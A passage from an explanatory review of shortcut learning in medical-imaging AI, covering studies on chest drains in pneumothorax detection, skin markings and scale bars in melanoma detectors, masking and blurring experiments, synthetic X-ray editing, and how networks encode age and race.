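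Several teams have since split tests in a similar way. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022, *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*) trained networks on Stanford X-rays and tested them on images from Stanford and NIH. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020, *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*) compared earlier models with their own. In Munich, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021, *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*) tested successive versions of an algorithm on 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs. Most recently, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026, *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*) studied MedCLIP, a network that learned from both X-rays and medical text.

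| Model | Test images | AUC with drains | AUC without drains |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH-trained network (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues) | NIH | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Stanford-trained networks (Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues) | Stanford | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| The same networks | NIH | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Published 2017 network, retested by Graf and colleagues | Public test set | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Best single network by Graf and colleagues | Public test set | 0.94 | 0.94 |
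| Earlier algorithm (Rueckel and colleagues) | Munich | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Final algorithm (Rueckel and colleagues) | Munich | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Classifier on MedCLIP's features (Pedersen and colleagues) | NIH | 0.84 | 0.81 |

When the controls stay the same, the overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for cases with and without drains, weighted by the share of cases in each group. On a Stanford test set that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues assembled with equal numbers of each, the networks scored 0.81, midway between 0.85 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without.

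The gap at NIH was almost twice as large as at Stanford. On drained cases from NIH, the Stanford networks scored 0.81, the same as on Stanford's own mixed test, so an external test made up mostly of treated patients could have made the networks appear to transfer without loss. Increasing the training data sixfold narrowed the gap at Stanford only slightly, from 0.10 to 0.08.

In the Munich data, the size of the collapse is unlikely to fully explain why the earlier algorithm did better on patients with drains. If doctors inserted drains mainly for large collapses, which are easier to see, a model could do better on those patients even if it ignored the drains. Rueckel and colleagues measured how far each lung had come away from the chest wall. Among patients with one collapsed lung, the distance was under 1 cm in 40% of those with drains and 41% of those without, and over 2 cm in 28% and 32%,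 respectively. The undrained collapses were no smaller, yet the algorithm's AUC was 0.17 lower on them.

Rueckel and colleagues also split the controls, 13% of whom had a drain but no visible pneumothorax. The earlier algorithm could not distinguish undrained cases from drained controls at all. Its AUC reached 0.86 for some sizes of collapse when the cases had drains and the controls did not. Comparing undrained cases with drained controls gives better evidence than splitting the cases alone, because it shows whether the drain or the disease has more influence on the score.

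### Models with little or no gap

A model can learn to detect a pneumothorax without relying on a chest drain. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* reports AUCs above 0.94 for two systems whose developers excluded all images with drains.

In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial product that detects 124 findings on chest X-rays, including drains. Its AUC for a simple pneumothorax (one that has not pushed the heart and windpipe aside) was 0.981. The researchers considered a drop in AUC of more than 0.05 clinically significant, and ruled out a drop that large for cases without a drain. Several of them worked for the company that sells the product, though Oakden-Rayner was also a co-author. The test images came from the same population as the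 training images, and only 65 simple pneumothoraces had no drain.

Seah and colleagues suggest that labelling drains as a separate finding taught the model to tell them apart from pneumothorax. Their one piece of circumstantial evidence is that the model's performance dropped most on patients who were not upright, and posture was the only one of the four features they examined that the training labels did not cover. But a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down, which could explain the drop.

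MedCLIP's small gap is harder to interpret. Pedersen and colleagues split both cases and controls by drain, so within each group either every patient had a drain or none did, and drains could not help the model rank them. The model could therefore score similarly in both groups and still rely somewhat on drains. The overall AUC of 0.839 was no higher than the score within the drained group, which suggests that drains added little to the ranking. However, software produced the drain labels for the controls, and when the researchers looked at five images, three labelled as having no drain did have one. They also cite a study by Sourget and colleagues in which six models of MedCLIP's general type all did better on X-rays with drains.

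### Correlated markers in cancer tissue

In pathology, the confounder can be another feature of the same tumour. Muhammad Dawood and colleagues examined models that predict molecular markers, such as a mutation in a particular gene, from microscope images of tissue. Developers hope these models will make testing faster and cheaper. The study, *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*), used more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. The University of Warwick describes it in *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (March 2026).

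Mutations in the BRAF gene often occur alongside microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. A model that detects the tissue changes that accompany MSI will therefore often predict BRAF mutations correctly. If researchers test it only on tumours with MSI, that cue no longer helps. Accuracy fell substantially when Dawood and colleagues tested models within groups like this one, or only on high-grade breast cancers. The university's account gives no figures for the falls, so they are hard to compare with the results for hips and drains.

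Tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks, gives a useful baseline. For certain markers, predictions from grade alone were right about 75% of the time, while the models were right just over 80% of the time. Much of what the models achieved was therefore already available from a routine report.

MSI and grade are real properties of the cancer, unlike the make of a scanner. But a model that relies on them may still mispredict its target marker, and doctors use these markers to choose treatments. A patient with MSI but no BRAF mutation would be especially likely to get a false positive. Part of the fall may have a different cause, because tumours that share a marker or a grade probably look more alike, which would make the task harder even for a model that had learned the right signal.

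### Unrecorded variables

Researchers can match patients or split test sets only by features that someone has recorded. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* therefore says that test sets need metadata identifying each subgroup. Many lack it, including the NIH and Stanford collections, which came without drain labels.

Some teams train a second network to supply the missing labels. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model (2026)* describes a drain detector that found every drain in its test set and was 97.1% accurate, but nobody checked the labels it gave other images. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation (2026)*, which proposes a way to reduce reliance on drains, used a detector with an AUC of 0.84 and kept only the images with very high or very low scores. Errors in such labels put some images in the wrong group,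 which usually makes the gap between the groups look smaller than it is.

A cue that nobody has thought of is a harder problem. *Beyond Metadata (2026)* cautions that a model's clinically important failures do not always match the metadata developers have. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find subgroups automatically, using an algorithm to group the diseased images by the network's internal features and then comparing a group with many errors to one with few. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group, so a person looking through both would probably have noticed the difference. The same method did not separate the known subgroups well on a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

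*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis (2026)* objects to this approach because training encourages networks to discard irrelevant variation, so the features may not reveal it. The objection is stronger for problems such as poor image quality than for shortcuts, since a cue that changes the model's diagnosis must affect its features.

Even when a confounder is recorded, matching on it doesn't work if it coincides with the diagnosis. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* reports that every photograph of diabetic retinopathy in its pooled collection came from a source with images 1,024 pixels wide, while photographs of the six other classes came from sources with images 512 pixels wide. A rule based on file width alone was right for 11,221 of 11,223 images. Almost no images from the other classes were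 as wide as the diabetic retinopathy images, so the researchers had no suitable controls and had to rebuild the collection.

### Small samples and real risk factors

Matching and splitting also discard most of the data. The fully matched hip set had 411 X-rays from 186 patients, out of 5,970 test images. Graf and colleagues had only 39 pneumothoraces without drains. With so few cases, the 95% margin of error on an AUC of 0.94 is about 0.05 either way by a standard approximation, so they could have missed a moderate gap. Seah and colleagues' model unexpectedly detected tension pneumothorax, the more dangerous kind, better in patients without drains than in the full test set. They attributed this to having only 49 cases of tension pneumothorax in total.

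Subgroups also overlap, so a performance gap that appears to belong to one may come from another. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* accounted for this overlap in mammograms. Distorted breast tissue raised the risk that a model would miss an abnormality, even after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age. Density and race were not significantly associated with misses.

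Matching can also remove legitimate evidence. Old age and low body weight are risk factors for hip fracture, and a recent fall is a good reason to suspect one. When Badgeley and colleagues matched on patient traits, the AUC fell to 0.67, but some of that drop may have come from removing information that a clinician would also consider. The further fall to 0.52, after they also matched on hospital variables, is harder to explain this way, because the make of a scanner is not evidence of a broken hip. But the hospital variables also included whether the order was a priority, which may reflect a doctor's well-founded suspicion.

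Whether a model should use such information depends partly on who reads its output. Badgeley and colleagues argue that a model working alone can benefit from patient and hospital variables, but that a radiologist using the model might count them twice. They simulated this double counting by combining the image model's prediction with the patient traits as if the two were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from the image and the traits together.

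## Hiding or altering parts of the image

Even well-matched groups of patients differ in ways that nobody has recorded. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing two versions of the same patient's image. If they erase a chest drain from an X-ray and run both versions through a model, the patient's age, illness, hospital and scanner are the same in both. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same image, so any difference between the two outputs comes from the edit. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between drains and high scores, and it is why DeGrave and colleagues swapped side markers between COVID-19 X-rays.

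The inference depends on the edit changing only what it was meant to change. Erasing a drain might also leave a smudge or remove part of the lung's edge, and the model might respond to that.

### Ink and scale bars

The ink experiment in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* covered 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas. With ink, the number of moles the detector wrongly flagged rose from 17 to 58, and the number of melanomas it caught rose from 22 to 23.

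The researchers then cropped the images to the lesion, which removed the ink. The detector now wrongly flagged only three moles, a specificity of 97.2%, and still caught every melanoma. If cropping had only removed the ink, specificity should have returned to about 84%, its level in the unmarked images. Something else in the surrounding skin may have been raising the scores of unmarked moles, or the detector may work better when the lesion fills the frame. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

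Staff had to photograph each lesion again after inking it, so the angle or lighting may have changed slightly. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) avoided this in a follow-up, *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, by adding the cue digitally. They took images of 107 moles and 23 melanomas and superimposed six scale bars, the small rulers that different manufacturers' equipment adds to a picture. They then ran every version through a melanoma detector already on the market.

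Without a bar, the detector's specificity was 87.9%. Four of the six bars cut it to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the detector flagged every harmless mole as suspicious because of a ruler. The other two bars had no significant effect on specificity, which suggests that the details of a bar's design matter. No bar significantly changed sensitivity. The AUC fell significantly with only two bars, in one case to 0.520, so at least two bars, like the ink, greatly reduced specificity but left the ranking mostly intact.

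### Blacking out the lesion

A more drastic test is to hide the disease and see what the model can still do. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) did this in stages with 2,594 images from the ISIC Archive, a public collection used in much skin-cancer research. First they blacked out the inside of the lesion but left its outline, which could still show the irregular border that is a sign of melanoma. Next they covered the outline with a black box. The size of the box still indicated the size of the lesion, and melanomas tend to be larger than moles, so in the last stage they made every box big enough to cover about 70% of the image.

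A year later, in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020), Bissoto, Valle and Avila repeated all four stages after replacing everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images, so that every picture had the same background.

| What the network could see | AUC, original background | AUC, averaged background |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Lesion blacked out, outline kept | 0.773 | 0.727 |
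| Box over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Box over about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 |

The largest box hid almost everything except a rim of skin, yet a network still scored an AUC of 0.711. The 2019 paper compares this with an AUC of 0.67 for 157 German dermatologists. The comparison is loose because the dermatologists read a different set of 100 images, but the network's result is clearly better than chance. Networks given completely blank images scored 0.50, as expected by chance.

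The right-hand column shows how much a mask can reveal. The background is the same in every image and the lesion is black, so only the black patch differs. The patch's outline alone gave an AUC of 0.727, and the size and position of a plain box gave 0.670. Even the largest box grew for very large lesions and was centred on the lesion, which presumably explains the 0.598. Much of the networks' performance with the lesion hidden therefore came from its shape and size, which are legitimate evidence. The surrounding skin added to that, most clearly in the last row, where it raised the AUC by 0.113.

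Bissoto and colleagues both trained and tested the networks on masked images. Their results show that the images contain predictive information outside the lesion, but a network trained on whole images might have ignored it.

The cues outside the lesion were present in more than one collection. Networks trained on ISIC images masked with the largest box scored 0.715 on images from a teaching atlas masked the same way. To identify the cues, Bissoto and colleagues labelled both collections by hand for seven candidates: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and skin patches. None was more than modestly correlated with malignancy. Either the networks were combining many weak cues, or the important cues were differences in equipment and procedure that people can't see. The researchers thought the second explanation more likely, though both could be true.

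They also tried to stop the networks from using the seven artefacts and concluded that existing methods were not ready. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, however, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) reported that two "unlearning" techniques reduced the bias from ink and rulers reasonably well. In one common version of unlearning, a second classifier learns to detect the artefact from the network's internal features, and training then adjusts those features to make the artefact harder to detect. Someone has to name and label the artefact first, so this doesn't help with cues that nobody can see.

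In one of the 2019 experiments, Bissoto and colleagues added information instead of removing it. They gave a model the whole image plus a map of where five patterns used by experts appeared, including the pigment network and streaks. The AUC did not improve. Models that received only the maps did worse than models that received only the skin around the lesion. The maps showed where each pattern was but not whether it was typical or atypical, which a dermatologist would also consider.

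### Blacking out the lungs

To find out whether an ordinary model relies on the surroundings, researchers have to train it on whole images and then test it on images with parts hidden. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues did this in *Mask of Truth* (2025), using 93,203 frontal chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. Their networks learned to recognise pneumonia, pneumothorax, an enlarged heart, atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung) and effusion (fluid around the lung).

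Software had already outlined the lungs in each X-ray. The researchers made versions with the lungs blacked out, either along the outline or with a rectangular box, and versions with everything except the lungs blacked out. They trained networks on each version and tested every network on all the versions.

For all five findings, the networks trained on whole X-rays scored higher on images without lungs than on images of the lungs alone. On the lung-only images, their AUCs for pneumonia, effusion and atelectasis were close to chance or below it. Networks trained and tested with a box over the lungs had AUCs of at least 0.74 on every finding. For pneumonia, a simple classifier given only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray projection scored 0.60, so the networks probably did more than infer those three things.

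Some of the evidence outside the lungs is legitimate. The heart lies between them and remains visible when only the lungs are blacked out, and fluid can collect just outside the software's outline of the lungs. But as the researchers widened the blacked-out area, performance on most findings did not drop sharply until most of the X-ray was covered, and performance on pneumonia stayed above chance until the whole image was covered.

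A radiology resident with five years' experience then read 75 images, covering every finding and every kind of masking. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of disease, and the resident found two, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still in view. This is good evidence that the networks were using something a clinician wouldn't recognise as disease, though it comes from a single reader. The resident also found the unmasked images difficult, partly because they came without the projection, which affects how large a heart looks.

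A common objection to masking is that a model may fail on a half-black X-ray simply because it is unlike anything in the training data. Sourget and colleagues' own measurements give this some support. They compared the network's internal features for each masked image with its features for the original, using a score that equals 1 when the two point in the same direction. The score averaged 0.90 for images without lungs and 0.76 for images with only the lungs. The near-chance results on lungs alone may therefore be partly due to how unusual those images were, and they do not show that the networks learned nothing from lungs.

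The objection that altered images are strange has much less force against the high scores on images without lungs. Strange images can easily make a model perform worse, but it is hard to see how they would help it rank sick patients above healthy ones. A score that holds up after the disease is removed is therefore more informative than one that drops after the surroundings are removed. A lung-shaped hole still reveals the lung's outline, which a model could use, so the versions with a rectangular box matter.

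The researchers also tested the networks on whole X-rays from NIH. Those trained on images with the lungs hidden had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.63, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for those trained on whole images. This would fit the idea that the cues around the lungs were specific to the Spanish data, but networks trained on precisely outlined lungs also did poorly (0.53 to 0.60), and every network trained on masked images was being tested on a kind of image it had never seen.

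### A glaucoma model that seemed sound

The same study ran the same tests on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, and at first the results were reassuring. Clinicians look for glaucoma in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and compare the disc's size with that of the cup, a hollow at its centre. Networks trained and tested on the disc alone had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for whole photographs. The AUC fell to 0.58 when the disc was hidden, and to 0.44 when a box hid its outline as well. These figures suggest that the useful information was in the disc.

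Sourget and colleagues then tested whether the networks were using the right property of the disc. Disc size is not in itself a sign of glaucoma. The researchers slightly enlarged the visible window around the disc in the glaucoma photographs and left the healthy ones unchanged. With this change alone, the AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0, meaning they ranked every glaucoma photograph above every healthy one.

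In training, each window had fitted its disc exactly, so the network could use the window's size as a measure of the disc's size. Clinicians can make a similar mistake and suspect glaucoma in people who merely have large discs. Disc size also varies between populations, so a model that relies on it could do badly on groups that are rare in its training data.

This test makes the 0.78 much less reassuring, but it doesn't prove that a network trained on whole photographs relies on disc size, because those photographs have no black border to measure. A masking experiment can confirm that a model uses the right part of the image without showing much about which features it uses there.

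### The same blur for radiologists and networks

Blurring removes information without leaving a blank area, and radiologists can read the blurred images too. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, used it to compare ten radiologists with networks that detect breast cancer on mammograms.

Their filter treats an image as a sum of patterns, from coarse to fine, and weakens the fine ones. It multiplies each pattern by exp(−D²/2D₀²), where D measures how fine the pattern is and D₀ is a cutoff the researchers choose. A pattern at the cutoff keeps 61% of its strength, and one twice as fine keeps about 14%. A lower cutoff blurs the image more. The study used nine settings, from no blur to one that affected patterns as wide as 4 mm on the breast.

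Each radiologist read the same 720 examinations once, with a random amount of blur, because someone who had already seen a sharp version would remember it. The networks read every examination at every setting. To compare the two despite the gaps in the radiologists' data, the researchers modelled the chance that a reader would call a breast malignant as

σ(b + μ + γ + ν)

where σ converts any number into a probability. The term b stands for the type of lesion, μ for the individual case, γ for the effect of that amount of blur on that type of lesion, and ν for the habits of the individual reader. Estimating all four together isolates γ.

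The effect of blur depended on the type of lesion. Blur made both radiologists and networks worse at detecting microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium. With larger soft tissue lesions, such as masses, blur had almost no effect on the radiologists, but it made the networks less confident and less able to separate malignant from non-malignant cases. When the researchers pooled the two types, radiologists and networks appeared about equally sensitive to blur.

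Seven radiologists also marked the most suspicious regions, up to three per image, in 120 of the examinations. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside those regions harmed the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image. Blurring only the marked regions did less harm. The fine detail that affected the networks' output was therefore mostly outside the marked regions.

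As with masks, the networks might have struggled with blurred mammograms only because they had never seen any. Makino and colleagues tested this by training new networks on blurred images. This helped only a little with microcalcifications, as expected if the blur had destroyed real evidence. With soft tissue lesions, the new networks separated the cases about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp images.

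So the networks didn't need the fine detail to find soft tissue lesions. The researchers conclude that the original networks used different features from radiologists, but the retraining result leaves some doubt about how the networks used those features. They may have treated fine texture as evidence of cancer, or its absence may have disrupted their predictions. Either way, they worked differently from the radiologists, who coped well with blurred mammograms despite also having no training on them. The finding held for two network designs, though it rests on only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions.

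### Adding a disease to a normal X-ray

Researchers can now use image generators to do the opposite experiment, adding a disease to a healthy patient's X-ray and watching how a model's predictions change. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool for this. It combines an existing model called RoentGen, which generates chest X-rays from written descriptions, with an existing general method for editing pictures. RoentGen was trained on X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital.

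The tool compresses a real X-ray into a smaller grid of numbers and adds random noise to it. RoentGen's network then removes the noise step by step, guided by a phrase such as "right upper lobe mass", and the tool expands the result back into an image. Enough of the original remains after the noise is added to preserve most of the patient's anatomy. Adding more noise allows a bigger change but preserves less of that anatomy.

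A radiologist and a radiology resident checked 800 edited X-rays, made by adding each of eight findings to 100 normal X-rays. They didn't know what each edit was supposed to add, and they judged 93% of the images realistic. Six of the findings appeared in 89% to 99% of the images that should have had them. The editing tool was less reliable with emphysema (76%) and lung nodules (70%), and the researchers dropped both.

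They then added one finding at a time to normal X-rays and ran the edited images through four published models, each of which scores an X-ray for many diseases. The models use different scales, so the researchers converted every score to a percentile, its rank among that model's scores for the whole collection.

All four models raised their scores for diseases that nobody had added. Adding fluid in the lungs (pulmonary oedema) changed the prediction for hernia, for example. Ark+, a foundation model, was the least affected overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. With ElixrB, another foundation model, scores for pneumonia and oedema rose by 58 to 75 points.

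The cue here is another disease rather than a scanner or a drain. The models seem to respond partly to whether a chest looks abnormal in general, much like the vision-language models that Akhtar and colleagues tested on tuberculosis. Some of this is understandable, because a radiologist might also hesitate between a mass and a pneumonia, but a higher score for hernia is harder to justify.

The main problem with the experiment is that the generator often changed more than the researchers asked for. When they requested oedema, 92% of the images also showed an enlarged heart, which is medically plausible because a failing heart is a common cause of oedema. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other findings. RoentGen was trained on images of hospital patients, in whom diseases occur together, and it reproduced those combinations.

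A higher score for an enlarged heart may therefore be correct. A higher score for pneumonia after a mass is added is also harder to interpret, because the heart may have grown too, and either change could be responsible. Cooke and colleagues dealt with part of this by comparing the models' predictions with what the two readers saw in the edited images. They also discarded images that looked unrealistic or contained an unintended finding outside the eight. They acknowledge that the edits may include subtle changes that no human reader can see, and a network might respond to those.

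### Retraining on edited X-rays

The same tool can produce training images. Cooke and colleagues trained a new model on real X-rays from 20,000 NIH patients and 136,000 synthetic ones, which they made by using the tool to add one finding at a time to artificial normal X-rays. The tool also added findings they hadn't requested, which made labelling awkward. For example, if the readers had seen an enlarged heart in 40% of the images with a given added disease, the researchers labelled every image with that disease 0.4 for an enlarged heart instead of yes or no.

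They compared the new model with a published one trained only on NIH X-rays. Each cell below lists the published model's AUC, then the new model's.

| Finding | NIH (internal) | Stanford | PadChest, Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 → 0.950 | 0.734 → 0.798 | 0.890 → 0.907 |
| Oedema | 0.766 → 0.901 | 0.702 → 0.762 | 0.762 → 0.796 |
| Effusion | 0.862 → 0.909 | 0.822 → 0.851 | 0.832 → 0.847 |
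| Pneumonia | 0.678 → 0.746 | 0.525 → 0.549 | 0.664 → 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 → 0.922 | not recorded | 0.784 → 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 → 0.854 | 0.565 → 0.578 | 0.841 → 0.833 |

The new model did better almost everywhere, and its scores rose much less for diseases that had not been added to the images. However, the smaller rise was measured on images made by the same tool that supplied the model's training data, so the model may partly have learned patterns specific to that tool. The AUCs on real X-rays are better evidence, and most of those gains are small outside the NIH data. For pneumonia at Stanford, the AUC rose from 0.525 to 0.549, still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

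It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from removing a shortcut. The new model trained on far more images, and those images carried information from a second hospital because RoentGen had been trained on data from Boston. The NIH data was also split differently for the two models. Models trained on larger collections of real X-rays still did better on most findings at outside hospitals. Ark+ scored 0.877 for pneumonia on the Spanish images, compared with 0.675 for the new model.

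Retraining also introduced a new error. Nearly all of the edited images showed a single disease, so the model learned that one finding makes others less likely and now tends to underestimate a second disease when a first is present. Cooke and colleagues suggest adding several findings to the same image or recalibrating the model during training. They describe the error as slight, but it could matter in practice because hospital patients often have more than one condition.

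## What else models can read from a medical image

Editing an image only tests cues that someone already suspects. To find out what other cues a model could pick up, researchers train a network to predict something other than disease and measure its accuracy. For example, networks can identify almost perfectly which scanner took a hip X-ray and which hospital a chest X-ray came from.

Training a whole network on the new task shows whether the images contain the information, and so whether a diagnostic model could also find it. Researchers can instead freeze a network that has already learned to diagnose and train only a small classifier, called a probe, on its internal features. The probe shows whether the network has encoded the information, but not whether the network uses it to diagnose.

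### Beans, beer and knee X-rays

A network can even predict a trait that leaves no mark on the body part in the picture. In 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research collection, to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes the accuracy for beans as moderate. Since what people eat does not show on a knee X-ray, accuracy clearly better than chance needs another explanation.

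Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that the researchers traced the result to confounders such as differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site markers. If people near one clinic eat fewer refried beans than people near another, a network that recognises the clinic will predict diet better than chance. The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Attempts to remove the cues were only marginally successful, and Hill said that if a network was prevented from learning one cue, it would learn another it had previously ignored.

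Studies that claim to have discovered a new sign of disease need more evidence than a network's ability to predict the disease from an image, since networks have also used knee images to predict whether people eat beans.

### Self-reported race

Networks can tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists can't do. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks on chest X-rays from Boston, Stanford and Emory University to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. They tested each network on the collection it was trained on and on the other two. They also tried to predict race from patient traits alone, to see whether those traits might explain the result.

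| Source of the prediction | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the training collection | 0.97–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from other collections | 0.91–0.98 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build combined | 0.64–0.65 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Body mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |

None of the traits came close to explaining the networks' performance. However, a network trained on data with equal disease rates across racial groups had an AUC of only 0.75. Balancing the data may have left too few training images, or patterns of disease may matter more than the other tests suggest.

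The team then tried to find which parts of the image held the information. Removing the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, made little difference. One ninth of the image was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole. Networks could still predict race from images filtered to keep only the finest detail, even though the radiologists on the team could not recognise these images as X-rays. Heavy blurring lowered the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72, still above chance.

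Information spread this widely could come from the patient's body or from how staff took the picture. Gichoya and colleagues found that networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital could still predict race, and took this as evidence against local differences in imaging practice as the explanation. But staff can position patients differently even within one hospital. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, found that view position was a major contributor to race detection. If patients in one group are more often X-rayed lying in bed, for example, the view gives a clue to race. Lotter (2024) examined settings of this kind in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* and found that reducing their influence also reduced underdiagnosis bias, the tendency to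 miss disease more often in some groups than in others.

How an image was acquired may not fully explain what models can read from it, and the explanation may differ between types of image. For heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalise well. Its experiments suggest that the networks predicted race through known confounders.

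A network trained to diagnose disease may retain much less of this information than one trained to predict race. Sutariya and Petersen trained a diagnostic network on the Boston X-rays, froze it and added a probe for race. The probe's AUC was 0.64 on Boston images and 0.62 on Stanford images. Freezing the network probably doesn't explain the whole difference from Gichoya's results, because Sutariya and Petersen also used only frontal views, kept one image per patient and distinguished four groups.

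In a comparison by Glocker and colleagues, diagnostic networks encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs. The second network had never learned to diagnose anything, so it can't have encoded race as a shortcut to a diagnosis. Any set of features rich enough to describe an image may encode race to some degree.

Gichoya and colleagues measured how well networks predict race, and they acknowledge that they did not establish any new disparities in diagnosis. They also wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups, but their experiments don't show this.

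### Checking the detector

A network trained to detect one property might respond to another, so the method needs controls. Zhang and colleagues' sharpness and contrast networks separated the two classes in the COVIDx collection without learning anything about COVID-19, but first all five network designs had to pass two tests, and they did. On Henry Ford images, where positives and negatives came from the same hospitals, the networks had to score an AUC close to 0.5, and they scored between 0.47 and 0.56. The researchers then altered the sharpness or contrast of one class, and the networks separated the classes perfectly.

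This approach can reveal a possible shortcut in a collection before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. It also exposed a difference between real X-rays and synthetic ones made by RoentGen, the generator behind the editing tool RoentMod. The contrast network's AUC was 0.05, which means it separated the two groups almost perfectly but with the labels reversed. Developers who add synthetic X-rays to their training data could therefore introduce a new shortcut if one diagnosis has a larger share of synthetic images than another.

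Some methods for detecting demographic signals in a model's features report them when none exist. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) tested a collection of these methods on artificial features with no demographic signal, and three reported one every time. On real chest X-rays, the researchers still found traces of sex, age and race in several networks' features, but fewer methods agreed once they excluded those three.

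### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a network uses the information it encodes by varying how much it encoded and observing how its diagnoses changed. The researchers trained networks on NIH chest X-rays to detect effusion and estimate the patient's age from the same internal features. A multiplier controlled how the age task changed those features during training. Positive values made them carry more information about age, negative values less, and zero gave an ordinary effusion model. The researchers trained five networks at each of 25 values.

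They then froze each network and used a probe to estimate age. The ordinary effusion models encoded some age information, since the probe was wrong by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the average age. A network trained only to estimate age was wrong by 6.4 years.

The researchers also measured each network's unfairness, meaning how much its true-positive and false-positive rates varied with patients' age. If networks were using age as a shortcut, those that encoded it more strongly should have been less fair. They repeated the experiment after dropping some patients from the training data to widen or remove the age difference between those with and without effusion. In the table, a positive correlation means that networks that encoded age more strongly tended to be less fair.

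| Training data | Extra age of patients with effusion | Correlation between age encoding and unfairness | Mean AUC for effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | About none | −0.12 (not significant) | 0.883 |
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.882 |
| Skewed | 11.2 years | 0.67 | 0.901 |

The clearest evidence comes from networks that encoded age equally well, with probe errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on balanced data and 47% in those trained on skewed data, a difference that a probe alone could not have revealed.

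Networks do sometimes use what they encode. When Brown and colleagues ran the same test on enlarged hearts in the Stanford X-rays, networks that encoded race more strongly were less fair (correlation 0.47). Some of the fairer networks diagnosed as well as the original.

A model can also be unfair without relying on the trait. The researchers tested a skin-disease model that encoded age strongly and was much less sensitive to acne in older patients. Changing how strongly the model encoded age had no significant effect on its unfairness. But the correlation between the two was 0.18, close to the 0.22 they counted as shortcut learning in the original chest data, so this is weak evidence that the model did not use age.

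The method has two limits. It requires training many new networks, so it tests a training procedure and a dataset more than any finished product. It also detects a network's use of age only through the effect on fairness, so it would miss a network that used age without making its error rates vary more with age.

### Demographic encoding at new hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found a much closer link between encoding and unfairness. They trained 3,456 networks on Boston chest X-rays with different methods and settings, probed them for age, sex and race, and compared how often each network missed disease in different groups. For networks that judged whether an X-ray was normal, the correlation between age encoding and the gap between age groups was 0.82. For pneumothorax and sex, it was 0.59.

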